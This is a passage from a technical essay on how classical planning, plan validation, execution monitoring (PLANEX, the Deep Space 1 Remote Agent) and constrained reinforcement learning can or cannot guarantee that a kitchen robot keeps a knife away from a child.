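For the kitchen robot, the rule could be dont-disturb(¬within-reach(knife, child)). It works only if PlaceOn lists the knife's coming within reach among its effects. Since this depends on where the child is, the engineer can write it as a conditional effect, which Weld and Etzioni's planner allows. In PDDL, it looks like this:

```
(when (child-near ?f) (within-reach ?o child))
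```

Suppose the child is standing at the table and the planner considers PlaceOn(knife, table). The test on the new effect returns true. The planner cannot disavow the effect, because the knife was out of reach at the start. To confront it, the planner would need a skill that gets the child away from the table, and the robot has none. The planner cannot evade the effect either, because nothing else would satisfy the rule once the knife is within reach. So it rejects the action and tries PlaceIn(knife, drawer), which leads to the drawer plan. If the kitchen had a counter with no child near it, PlaceOn(knife, counter) would also be acceptable, because the condition of the harmful effect would be false there.

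Without the conditional effect, within-reach does not appear in PlaceOn. The test then returns "false" for every effect, and the planner accepts the table plan despite following its procedure correctly.

Weld and Etzioni leave this problem to whoever writes the operators. They avoid the ramification problem by banning general rules from which a planner could derive indirect effects, and they require every operator to list every predicate it changes. They call this unpalatable but standard practice in planning.

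An engineer could instead write the rule as dont-disturb(¬on(knife, f) ∨ ¬child-near(f)). This needs no extra effect, because PlaceOn already adds on(knife, table), and the test then returns child-near(table). But the rule covers only surfaces. A knife in an open drawer beside the child is just as easy to reach, and would need a second dont-disturb rule. If the drawer is near the child, that second rule would also exclude the drawer plan, because the knife lies in the open drawer for a moment before the robot closes it. The robot would then have to refuse the order, whereas a restore rule would allow the drawer plan.

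### Constraints on the whole plan in PDDL3

Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, gave PDDL a notation for rules about the entire sequence of states that a plan produces. Before this, a PDDL goal could describe only the final state. The knife rule for surfaces looks like this:

```
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?k - knife ?f - surface)
    (not (and (on ?k ?f) (child-near ?f))))))
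```

It excludes both the table plan and the plan in which a one-gripper robot puts the knife on the table while it opens the drawer. Other constraints concern order and timing.

| Constraint | Meaning | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | No knife ever lies on a surface near a child |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | The chopping board is clean at some point |
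| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | The robot does not pick the knife up again after putting it down |
| sometime-before φ ψ | If φ is true in a state, ψ was true in an earlier one | The knife is clean before it is in the drawer |
| always-within t φ ψ | Whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or at most t later | If the stove is on with no pan on it, it is off within a minute |

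An engineer can put constraints in the problem file, where they apply to one task, or in the domain file, where they apply to every task in the kitchen. Gerevini and Long intended constraints in the domain file to express safety conditions, legal requirements and operating procedures. A robot could physically violate these, but a plan that does so is invalid.

The always constraint differs from dont-disturb when the danger exists from the start. If the knife is already next to the child when the robot receives its order, the always constraint is false in the initial state, so no plan is valid, not even one that puts the knife away. Dont-disturb would allow that plan, but it would also allow the robot to ignore the knife. An always-within constraint suits this situation better because it can require the knife to be in the drawer within a given time.

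PDDL3 also has soft constraints, which a plan may violate at a price. The engineer gives each one a penalty, and the planner tries to minimise the total of the penalties and other costs, such as time. This is risky for a safety rule. If leaving the knife near the child costs 10 points, each second costs one point, and using the drawer takes 15 seconds longer than using the table, the planner should choose the table. Gerevini and Long point out that it may be impossible to know how large a penalty must be to outweigh every possible saving. They suggest limiting the other cost instead, for example by minimising

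(number of violations) + 1 − 1/(total time).

If the total time is at least one unit, a plan that follows the rule scores less than 1, however long it takes, and a plan that breaks it scores at least 1. PDDL3.0 does not measure how badly a plan violates a constraint, so leaving a knife within reach for one second counts the same as leaving it there for an hour.

Many planners do not support constraints. The reference site Planning.wiki rates support for them as medium and their use as low. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) translates a problem with constraints into an equivalent one without them, which an ordinary planner can solve. For the knife rule, such a translation could add a precondition to PlaceOn that the object is not a knife or no child is near the surface.

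An always constraint is a rule about states, so it does not cover the middle of an instantaneous action. Planners with durative actions (actions that take time) can cover part of this gap. In an example by Wang and Abdulaziz, a robot takes between two and five time units to move through a door, and the door must stay open throughout. PlaceOn could similarly require that no child be near the surface from when the arm starts moving until the knife is down. The planner would then reject any plan in which another action in the model brought the child to the table during that time.

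### Checking a finished plan

A plan validator calculates the full state after every action as it replays a plan, so it can also check constraints. It then covers guarantee 3 as well as guarantees 1 and 2. The best-known validator, described in *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), also suggests how to repair a faulty plan. *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, by the same researchers, describes using it to develop a tool that lets people and software build plans together. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used VAL to check plans against PDDL3 safety constraints and trained a language model on the plans that passed.

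Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found a bug in the plan validator VAL, which sometimes confused two different facts. If an action required P(OA, OB) and the state contained P(O, AOB), VAL treated the precondition as true. Both pairs of names spell OAOB when run together. They used this bug to construct faulty plans that VAL accepted. It had not shown up on the planning-competition problems they tested, which suggests that testing a validator on standard problems is not enough.

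They wrote their own validator and proved in Isabelle that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. Their definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL, so a person can more easily check that it is correct. The validator is about as fast as VAL on most of the competition problems.

The proof does not cover the command-line interface or the parser that reads the PDDL files. The validator also does not support PDDL3 constraints, which is a more serious limitation for the knife example. An engineer would first have to translate the knife rule into preconditions, and the check would be only as reliable as that translation.

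### Proving that no plan reaches a forbidden state

A validator checks one plan at a time. An engineer may want to know that no sequence of the robot's skills can ever put the knife next to the child, whether a planner, a person or a language model chooses them. One way to establish this is to write a planning problem whose goal is the forbidden state, and prove that it has no solution. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, define a certificate that a separate program can check. In its simplest form, it is a set *S* of states with three properties:

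- The initial state is in *S*.
- No goal state is in *S*.
- Every action that can run in a state in *S* leads to another state in *S*.

The robot starts in *S* and can never leave it, so it can never reach the goal. Conversely, if the problem has no solution, the set of all states the robot can reach has these three properties, so every unsolvable problem has a certificate.

With the original operators, the knife problem has no certificate, because the table plan reaches the forbidden state. Now suppose that PlaceOn has the extra precondition from the translated knife rule, and that the child is at the table. Let *S* contain every state in which child-near(table) is true and on(knife, table) is false. The initial state is in *S*, and the forbidden state is not. Only PlaceOn(knife, table) could add on(knife, table), and its new precondition is false everywhere in *S*. No operator changes child-near(table).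 Every action therefore keeps the state in *S*, so *S* is a certificate. If the kitchen has 20 facts, *S* contains 2¹⁸ = 262,144 states, but the checker does not need to list them. It tests each operator against the formula child-near(table) ∧ ¬on(knife, table), where ∧ means "and".

Other problems can need far longer formulas. Eriksson and colleagues extended the planner Fast Downward to produce certificates and tested it on 702 unsolvable problems, allowing the planner 30 minutes per problem and the checker four hours. With the more successful of two search heuristics, the ordinary planner found that 223 of the problems had no solution and gave no answer for the rest within its limits. The version that wrote certificates found 191 unsolvable, and the checker confirmed 155 of these.

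The programs that check certificates also need checking. Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, found a critical bug in Helve, Eriksson's checker for a later type of certificate. Helve was supposed to test whether every action in a set A was also in a set B. Because of a wrong variable name, it tested whether every action in B was in B, which is always true. Helve could therefore in principle accept a faulty certificate stating that a solvable problem has no solution, for example that the knife can never reach the child. Nicodemus was building a formally verified replacement but had not finished it when he submitted his thesis. For problems with durative actions, Wang and Abdulaziz translate the planning problem into a network of timed automata (state machines with clocks). Both the translation and the program that checks the resulting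 certificate have correctness proofs in Isabelle. Existing planners cannot produce certificates of this type, as Nicodemus notes, so the method does not verify their reports that no plan exists.

### Complete information and a static world

Weld and Etzioni's rules, like validators and certificates, rely on the assumptions of classical planning: the initial state is fully known, each action has one outcome, and only the robot changes the world. At the end of their paper, they say the most important open problem is to weaken the assumptions of complete information and a static world.

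An error about the initial state is particularly harmful with dont-disturb, because that state determines what the rule protects. Suppose the perception system wrongly reports that the knife is already within the child's reach. The planner will then disavow the harmful effect of PlaceOn(knife, table) and put the knife beside her.

A proof that a forbidden state is unreachable does not need some of these assumptions, because it covers every possible sequence of actions. If an engineer adds an operator for the child walking to the table, the proof must cover her movements too. The extra precondition on PlaceOn is no longer enough, since the robot could put the knife on the table while she is away and she could walk up to it afterwards. No certificate exists until the engineer adopts a stricter rule, such as never putting a knife on the table. The engineer can also write a separate operator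 for each possible outcome of an action, and include in *S* every initial state that he or she thinks possible. This does not work for finding plans, because a planner would treat the child's movements as steps it could choose. It might produce a plan in which she walks away from the table and the robot then puts the knife there.

Asimov's law also covers harm through inaction. If someone else leaves a knife next to the child, a robot that does nothing still satisfies dont-disturb. Weld and Etzioni considered extending their rules to other people's actions, so that the robot would try to stop people from breaking the rules and to clean up after them. They conceded that the robot does not know what the people around it are trying to do, so it might undo their work or tidy up before they have finished, which they would probably find extremely annoying. With incomplete information, it might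 also turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent.

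## Checking the world while a plan runs

Even after a validator accepts the plan for fetching BOX1 from the next room, the robot can miss the doorway, lose the box on the way or find that someone has moved it. Shakey used PLANEX to detect such failures. Fikes (1971) explains in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* that it was needed because actions may not achieve what they should, sensors may supply inaccurate data, and a mechanical device introduces errors as it moves.

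PLANEX worked out in advance which facts about a situation mattered to the plan. Comparing the whole situation with the planner's prediction would not have worked. Fikes and Nilsson explain that the two rarely match exactly and don't need to, because most facts have no bearing on the plan. Making a new plan after every step would have been far too slow. In tests by Fikes and colleagues, STRIPS took between 3 and 14 minutes to find plans of four to seven steps and prepare them for PLANEX.

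### Kernels and the triangle table

A kernel is the set of facts that must hold at a given point for the rest of the plan to work. A plan of *n* steps has *n* + 1 kernels, one before each step and one after the last. PLANEX calculates them backward from the goal. Let *Pᵢ* be the facts that STRIPS used to prove the precondition of step *aᵢ*. Then:

- *Kₙ₊₁* = the facts that STRIPS used to prove the goal
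- *Kᵢ* = *Pᵢ* ∪ (*Kᵢ₊₁* \ add(*aᵢ*))

Before step *i*, in other words, the robot needs whatever that step requires, plus whatever comes later and step *i* will not supply.

A triangle table stores all the kernels together. It has a row for each step and a final row for the goal. Column 0 holds facts from the initial model, and each further column holds the facts that one step adds. For the box plan, it looks like this:

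| | Column 0: initial model | Column 1: added by GOTHRU | Column 2: added by PUSHTHRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1: GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) | INROOM(ROBOT, R1); CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2) | | |
| Row 2: PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) | INROOM(BOX1, R2); CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2); doors connect both ways | INROOM(ROBOT, R2) | |
| Row 3: goal | BOX(BOX1) | (empty) | INROOM(BOX1, R1); [INROOM(ROBOT, R1)] |

GOTHRU needs the two facts in row 1. PUSHTHRU needs every fact in row 2, including the robot's presence in R2, which GOTHRU adds. That fact does not appear in row 3 because PUSHTHRU deletes it. PUSHTHRU adds the new positions of the robot and the box, but the goal needs only the box's position, so the robot's position is in square brackets and PLANEX ignores it.

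Kernel *i* is the rectangle that runs from row *i* down to the last row and from column 0 across to column *i* − 1, leaving out anything in brackets:

- **Kernel 1:** The robot is in R1, BOX1 is a box in R2, and D1 connects the two rooms in both directions.
- **Kernel 2:** The robot is in R2, and the rest is as in kernel 1.
- **Kernel 3:** BOX1 is a box in R1.

The model also contains CONNECTS(D2, R2, R3), but no kernel does. Someone could brick up door D2 without affecting the plan.

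According to Fikes, kernel *i* guarantees that the robot can run steps *i* to *n* and will reach the goal, provided that the kernel is true in the robot's surroundings and the actions have the effects that their operators describe. This holds because kernel *i* contains what step *i* needs, and running the step makes kernel *i* + 1 true. Fikes compares kernels to the assertions that Robert Floyd used to prove computer programs correct. Those assertions also state what must be true at each point for the rest of the program to succeed.

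### Skipping, repeating and re-binding steps

After each action, PLANEX looks for the highest-numbered kernel that is true, starting with the goal. If the goal's kernel is true, it stops. If kernel *i* is the first one it finds to be true, it runs step *i*. In the box example, this rule covers several surprises:

- Someone pushes BOX1 into R1 before the robot sets off. Kernel 3 is true, so PLANEX skips both steps.
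- The robot misses the doorway and stays in R1. Only kernel 1 is true, so PLANEX repeats GOTHRU.
- The robot loses the box in the doorway and arrives in R1 without it. Kernel 1 is true again, so the robot goes back for the box.

If the robot ends up in R3, none of these kernels holds. PLANEX can still continue because its plan is generalized, with parameters in place of many constants. In this task, BOX1 and R1 stay fixed, while the robot's starting room, the box's room and both doors are parameters. Kernel 1 of the generalized plan then holds with R3 as the starting room and D2 as the first door, so PLANEX runs GOTHRU(D2, R3, R2).

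Shakey did something similar in a real experiment, which the group filmed. The robot was supposed to go from one room through a second into a third, but in the second room it discovered a box blocking the next door. PLANEX found another way to fill in the parameters of the same plan and sent the robot through a fourth room instead.

Fikes and colleagues open their 1972 paper with a more ambitious story. A robot plans to push BOX1 to a window, climb on it, close the window and then turn off a light. On the way, it discovers another box already under the window. PLANEX substitutes it for BOX1 and continues the plan. They note in a footnote that the scenario is imaginary, since Shakey could not close windows or turn off light switches.

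The second box can replace BOX1 here because the goal concerns the window and the light, so the box remains a parameter. PLANEX was less flexible in the box-fetching task. Any box in R1 would have satisfied the goal, but STRIPS had proved the goal using BOX1, and PLANEX kept BOX1 as a constant. If someone had put a different box in R1, the robot would still have gone to fetch BOX1. Fikes and colleagues knew of a more general method but left it out to avoid the extra complication.

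When no kernel is true under any choice of parameters, PLANEX calls STRIPS again. Fikes described an example run that he expected but had not yet seen. The robot has to push three boxes together, and its model contains three errors: box B1 is in the wrong place, box B5 is missing, and a closed door is recorded as open. The robot bumps into B5, takes a picture of it, adds it to the model and repeats the step. It finds nothing where B1 should be, takes another picture and corrects B1's position. B1 is already next to B2, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together. At the closed door, PLANEX gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal. STRIPS finds a detour through a third room that makes the kernel before the last step true, and PLANEX then finishes the original plan.

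### Facts that PLANEX did not check

In this example, the GOTO skill detects the missing box and corrects the model. PLANEX itself checks only the model, so it guarantees detection of departures from the plan (guarantee 5) only for facts that are in a kernel and that the robot's sensing keeps up to date.

Suppose PlaceOn has the precondition clear-of-children(table), and the kitchen robot is following the table plan. The condition belongs to the kernels before MoveTo and before PlaceOn. If the child comes to the table while the robot is driving there, and the camera sees her, PLANEX will not let the robot put the knife down. If she arrives after the robot has put it down, the final kernel is still true, because it contains only on(knife, table), and PLANEX reports success with the knife beside her. A PDDL3 constraint that no knife may ever lie near a child would not change this by itself,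 because PLANEX derives kernels only from preconditions and the goal. PLANEX also checks only between steps, so it would miss a child who arrives while the arm is coming down.

Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge that the monitor relied on the robot's feedback being correct. It did not allow for sensor error when a kernel fact appeared to be false, and it did not trigger another reading when it could not determine whether a fact was true. Later work at the same institute left the problem open. In *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, Wilkins (1984) describes a monitor that could use a plan's recorded rationale to find repairs, but it assumed that new information arrived as predicates and did not deal with producing them from sensor data. If a box slips away undetected and the model records the push as complete, a monitor of this kind will treat the goal as satisfied while the box is in the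 wrong room.

Fikes's algorithm does not count attempts, so it can repeat a failing action indefinitely. If the gripper never opened, the kernel before PlaceOn would stay true, and the robot would keep trying to put the knife down.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA gave control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft to the Remote Agent, software that planned from an explicit model and monitored its own plans. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes its three main parts. A planner built plans from written constraints on the spacecraft's activities, and an executive carried them out. A third program, Livingstone, inferred the state of the hardware from commands, sensor data and models of the components, and suggested repairs.

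The executive had a check much like PLANEX's. According to Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, each task entered the properties it depended on in a table. A background program compared this table with a database of what was true on board. If a property failed, the program had to interrupt the tasks that relied on it.

The Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May. It handled a simulated camera fault by making a new plan. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* reports that, less than 24 hours into the experiment, it failed to turn off the ion engine after starting it. The spacecraft was in no danger, but the engineers stopped the experiment with about 70 percent of its objectives complete.

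The plan was not at fault. Two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, had stopped in the executive, each waiting for the other. Programmers call this a deadlock. It came about as follows:

1. The first thread checked a counter, found that no new event had occurred, and decided to sleep until one did.
2. Before it fell asleep, the event occurred.
3. The thread then went to sleep, having missed the event.
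4. The second thread waited for a signal that only the first could send.

The programmers had left out a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt, around the check and the decision to sleep. The error caused a problem only if an event occurred in the brief interval between the two. It had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing.

Two years earlier, Havelund's group at NASA had found the same error elsewhere in the executive. They used SPIN, a model checker, which examines every order in which the steps of concurrent programs can occur. They spent about 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, in which SPIN found five errors. One was in the background program that watched for broken properties. The program could miss a change that arrived after it checked the database but before it went to sleep, so tasks would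 go on relying on a property that no longer held. The system would then have failed to provide guarantee 5 even for facts it had listed and sensed. The group proposed a critical section to prevent this, but programmers later wrote the code that failed in flight, and nobody ran a model checker on it.

After the deadlock, the group tried to find the fault over a weekend without talking to the engineers who had already diagnosed it. One team read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. A second team wrote a small model of those lines in Java and found the deadlock with the group's tool Java PathFinder, which translates Java for SPIN. This is good evidence that model checking can confirm such an error quickly. It is weaker evidence that model checking would have found this one without clues, because the researchers knew that something had gone wrong in communication between the planner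 and the executive, and some recognized the pattern from 1997. They had also simplified the code by hand, without proving that the simplification preserved every error.

The engineers wrote a patch, but the mission team decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. A six-hour experiment that Friday achieved the remaining objectives with the old code. During the experiment, supporting software unexpectedly failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. The Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence, but its record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the actual state. Nayak and colleagues report that the mismatch was harmless.

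### An objection to written models

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argues that classical artificial intelligence manipulates symbols with little connection to physical reality, and that "the world is its own best model". Because the world is always up to date and contains every detail, Brooks argued, a robot should sense it often instead of maintaining a description of it. For planning, the objection is that a guarantee about a plan applies to the description, which may not match the world the robot acts in. Matching them was easier for Shakey than it would be for a robot in a home, because Shakey worked in what *New Approaches* describes as specially prepared rooms with large painted blocks.

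Brooks's robot Allen worked without a plan. It treated each sonar echo as a force pushing it away, stronger at close range, and moved in the direction of the combined force. Allen would sit in the middle of a room and scurry away when a person approached. A separate reflex stopped it when something was right in front of it. Unlike a robot running PLANEX, a kitchen robot with this reflex would stop for a child in its path even if children did not appear in any operator.

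The same reflex would not keep the robot from leaving a knife on a table next to her, since she is not in its way. Someone has to state a rule against this, in a form that connects the knife, the table and the child. Brooks points out that his robots' seemingly goal-directed behavior emerges from simpler behaviors that have no goal. Such a robot has no sequence of steps that a validator could check before it moves, and no list of the conditions on which its success depends. A program can calculate that list from written operators. The list may be incomplete, but an engineer can read it and see that it does not mention a child. Language models that receive feedback in text can also change their plans when something unexpected happens, but without operators nobody can calculate which facts the feedback must include.

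A robot can have both kinds of protection. Shakey's GOTO skill reacted to bumps while PLANEX monitored the plan's execution. On Deep Space 1, a single command from the ground or the spacecraft's own fault protection could switch off the Remote Agent, regardless of what the agent's model contained.

A written effect is also a prediction that can be wrong. Fikes and colleagues considered an operator whose add list includes a fact that the skill consistently fails to make true. They suggested removing the fact from the list, narrowing the precondition to cases where the skill achieves it, or repairing the skill. They had no algorithm for any of these corrections, and remarked that the problem arises only with real robots, not simulated ones.

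## Options: skills in reinforcement learning

A STRIPS operator gives each action exactly one outcome, so it cannot accurately describe a gripper that drops the cup one time in ten. Reinforcement learning instead allows an action to have several possible outcomes, each with a probability. It is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

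The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the robot is in some state *s* and chooses a primitive action *a*, such as a small movement of one joint. The MDP gives the probability of each possible next state and the expected reward, both of which depend only on *s* and *a*. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

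Planning a household task one joint movement at a time would take far too long. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, therefore added options, which are reinforcement learning's version of skills. An option has three parts:

- The initiation set *I* contains the states in which the robot may start the option.
- The policy *π* chooses primitive actions while the option runs.
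- The termination condition *β* gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

In an option for opening a door, the initiation set might contain the states in which a door is present. The policy would reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination condition would be met once the door is open. The termination condition can also end an option that has gone wrong, for example if something has knocked the arm out of the region where the policy works.

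### Option models and a small example

To plan with options, a robot needs to know where each one leads. The option model has two parts. If option *o* starts in state *s* and runs for *k* steps, where *k* may vary from run to run, they are:

- *r(s, o)* = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ
- *p(s, o, s′)* = the sum over all *k* of γᵏ × (probability that *o* ends in *s′* after *k* steps)

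The best value that the robot can achieve with its options then satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over *o* of [ *r(s, o)* + Σ *p(s, o, s′)* V(s′) ]

Here *o* ranges over the options that can start in *s*, and the sum is over all end states *s′*. A planner can start with arbitrary values and apply the equation repeatedly until the values converge.

Sutton and colleagues showed that options can speed up planning, using a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. A move succeeds with probability 2/3 and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions. Each room has two options, one for reaching each of its hallways. When the goal was a hallway, planning with these options produced a complete and optimal policy after two rounds of updates, while with primitive moves alone, correct values spread by only one cell per round.

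Suppose that in a simpler grid, a failed move leaves the robot where it is, γ is 0.9, and the only reward comes from the goal, which has value 1. To advance one cell, the robot needs one step with probability 2/3, two steps with probability 1/3 × 2/3, and so on. Multiplying each probability by the discount for that number of steps and adding the results gives 0.6 + 0.18 + 0.054 + … = 6/7, or about 0.86. Each cell on the route therefore multiplies the value by 6/7. The robot can leave its room through a north or an east hallway.

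| | North hallway | East hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Cells from robot to hallway | 3 | 2 |
| Option model, *p(s, o, hallway)* | (6/7)³ ≈ 0.63 | (6/7)² ≈ 0.73 |
| Cells from hallway to goal | 4 | 8 |
| Value of hallway | (6/7)⁴ ≈ 0.54 | (6/7)⁸ ≈ 0.29 |
| Value of choosing the option | 0.63 × 0.54 ≈ 0.34 | 0.73 × 0.29 ≈ 0.21 |

The robot should go north, although the east hallway is closer.

The 0.63 in the table combines the probability of reaching the north hallway with a discount for the time the trip takes. The robot is certain to get there eventually, so the number is below 1 only because of the discount. An option that reached the hallway in a single step 70 percent of the time, and ended up somewhere else otherwise, would have the same entry (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63). For a robot carrying a knife, arriving late is very different from ending up somewhere else.

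If the option models are correct, a policy found this way achieves the value that the planner calculated. Sutton and colleagues call this the value achievement property. It is the closest counterpart to soundness in classical planning, but it concerns the average over many runs, whereas soundness applies to every run of the plan.

### Dropping an option midway

So far, the robot has followed each option until it ends. Sutton and colleagues proved that it can do at least as well by reconsidering its choice at every time step. Let *Q(s, o)* be the value of continuing option *o* from state *s*, and *V(s)* the value of choosing again under the current policy. By the interruption theorem, dropping the option whenever *Q(s, o)* < *V(s)* never lowers the value of any state, and it raises the value of every state from which such an interruption could occur.

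To see why, suppose that the robot interrupts an option only once, in state *s*, and then returns to its old policy. Nothing before *s* changes. From *s* onward, the robot expects *V(s)* instead of the smaller *Q(s, o)*, so its total expected reward cannot be lower. The same argument applies to a second interruption, a third, and so on.

In one example, a robot crosses a plane using seven options, each of which drives it straight to a landmark. Following every option to its end takes 600 steps. With interruption, the robot cuts the corners and needs 474, while the best possible path takes 425. Interruption adds little computation because the planner has already calculated the values.

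PLANEX checked only between steps, but a robot that compares values at every time step could stop its arm partway down if a child arrived. This works only if the state includes the child's location, the reward penalizes leaving a knife beside her, and the values are accurate. The theorem also allows a robot on its way to the drawer to drop that option and put the knife on the table if doing so has the higher value, because "no worse" in the theorem means only that the expected reward is no lower.

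### Options and operators compared

An operator describes a skill, whereas an option contains the skill itself.

| | Operator | Option |
|---|---|---|
| When the skill may start | Precondition | Initiation set |
| How the robot moves | Not described | Policy |
| When the skill stops | Not described | Termination condition |
| What the skill changes | Add and delete lists | Option model |
| What stays the same | Everything not mentioned | Part of each end state in the option model |

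The precondition of PlaceOn is a short formula that an engineer can read and a theorem prover can use, whereas an option's initiation set is just a set of states. A readable rule, such as "the battery charger is in sight", may define that set, but so may a neural network that takes in camera images. If the network only returns yes or no for a given image, STRIPS cannot use it to search for helpful operators and PLANEX cannot use it to calculate kernels, although researchers later found ways to derive symbols from options.

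An option's model can also be much larger than a STRIPS operator. McGovern, Precup and colleagues note in *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs* that their approach keeps the original states instead of grouping them into larger ones. In a kitchen with 20 yes-or-no facts, an option that can start anywhere needs a prediction for each of 1,048,576 states. PlaceOn covers all of these with two preconditions and three effects, because the frame assumption is that all other facts stay the same. The four-room models stayed small only because each option usually had two possible end states.

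Option models have an advantage when nobody knows all the reasons an option can fail. A robot can learn a model by running the option many times from each state and averaging the results. If the knife sticks to the gripper in 5 percent of trials, the model includes that outcome even if no engineer anticipated it. This avoids part of the qualification problem, but it requires many trials and still misses any factor not included in the state.

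With an exact model, some of the six guarantees still hold in another form. If the only reward comes from reaching the goal, a value of zero means that no choice of options can reach the goal from that state (guarantee 4). The Bellman equation has a unique solution, so anyone with the model can check a set of values by substituting them into the equation for every state (guarantee 6). Guarantees 1 and 2 become statements about probability. When a neural network estimates the values, an estimate of zero no longer proves that the goal is unreachable.

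### Options that can start anywhere

Sutton and colleagues supplied most of their options by hand. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed how to learn them during the task. The user specifies only the number of options, and the method adjusts the parameters of each option's policy and termination condition to raise the expected reward. If the current option is worth less in some state than a fresh choice, the update makes the option more likely to end there, so training builds a form of interruption into the option.

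In the four-room grid, the options that option-critic learned tended to end near doorways, although the experimenters had not marked doorways as important. When they moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, option-critic recovered faster than two methods without options.

Option-critic does not learn initiation sets. Bacon and colleagues assume that every option can start in every state, which they call perhaps the biggest remaining limitation of their work. They add that most option-discovery algorithms assume the same. *Learning Abstract Options* (2018) and *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) also make this assumption, and *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, still lists it as common.

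If an option's initiation set contains every state, it gives a planner no information about when to use the option. The kitchen robot could start PlaceIn(knife, drawer) with the drawer closed. It might learn not to, because the attempt earns no reward, but what it learned would be encoded in the numerical values that the network assigns to options. An engineer could not tell from those values that the drawer must be open, and they might be wrong in a kitchen unlike those in training.

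Some methods learn where options should start. *LISPR* (2020) trains a predictor of success for each option. This is closer to a precondition, but a robot that starts an option whenever its predicted chance of success is at least 90 percent should still expect up to one failure in ten. *Options of Interest* (2020) replaces the initiation set with an interest function, which learns how strongly to favor each option in each state. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) reports that this method still allows every option to start everywhere. It also questions whether an initiation set should represent where an option can run, and argues that initiation sets are useful for saving computation, because they leave fewer options to consider. On that view, the initiation set is not a precondition and provides no basis for guarantee 1.

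### When the average gain outweighs a rare harm

All the methods above maximize expected reward, which allows a rare harm if the usual benefit is large enough. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues plan flights for a reconnaissance plane that earns points for each site it observes. Running out of fuel causes a crash and loses the plane 100 points. A detour that raises the risk of a crash by 10 percentage points is therefore worthwhile if it earns more than 10 points.

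Suppose again that the kitchen robot loses one point per second and that putting the knife in the drawer takes 15 seconds longer than leaving it on the table. If the robot leaves the knife on the table, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the child cuts herself, and the designer has set the penalty for that at 10,000 points.

- Table: expected loss of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 points
- Drawer: certain loss of 15 points

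The optimal policy is to use the table. Over 1,000 such tasks, the robot saves about four hours, and the chance of at least one injury is 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The planner has made no error, and its model may be perfectly accurate.

A penalty above 15,000 points would reverse the choice. But if the chance of injury were 1 in 10,000, the penalty would have to exceed 150,000, so no finite penalty rules out every small risk. Discounting also weakens the penalty for later injuries. With γ = 0.9, an injury 50 steps after the robot puts the knife down carries only about half a percent of the full penalty (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), so the expected loss from using the table falls from 10 points to about 0.05.

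### Limits on expected cost

One repair is to limit harm separately instead of including it in the reward, so the designer no longer has to decide how much saved time would offset an injury. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines a constrained MDP in which each kind of harm has its own cost function *C* and limit *d*. The robot maximizes its expected reward among the policies that keep each expected discounted cost at or below its limit.

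The limit still applies to an average. If an injury has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and there is no discounting, then the table has an expected cost of 0.001. Assume the drawer's is 0. With a limit of 0.0005, the best policy is to use the table half the time, chosen at random. Only a limit of zero excludes the table. A learner that estimates costs from experience would have trouble enforcing a limit of zero, because a robot that always used the table would still have a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 tasks without an injury.

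In practice, even the average may exceed its limit during training. The algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization* changes the policy in small steps and checks an approximation of the cost before each one. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) says the algorithm is guaranteed in theory to nearly satisfy the constraints throughout training. Another common method, the Lagrangian method, subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight while the policy is over its limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy may violate its constraints while the weight is still adapting, and that the method is not a hard safety filter.

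Other work limits the cost of the worst outcomes. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), whose motivating example is a cleaning robot that must avoid stairs, can constrain the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. For the knife on the table, the average cost over all outcomes is 10 points. Among the worst 1 percent of outcomes, one in ten is an injury, so their average cost is 1,000 points. A limit of 500 points on the average over the worst 1 percent would exclude the table, but the same limit on the overall average would allow it. Both limits would allow the table if the probability of injury were 1 in 10,000.

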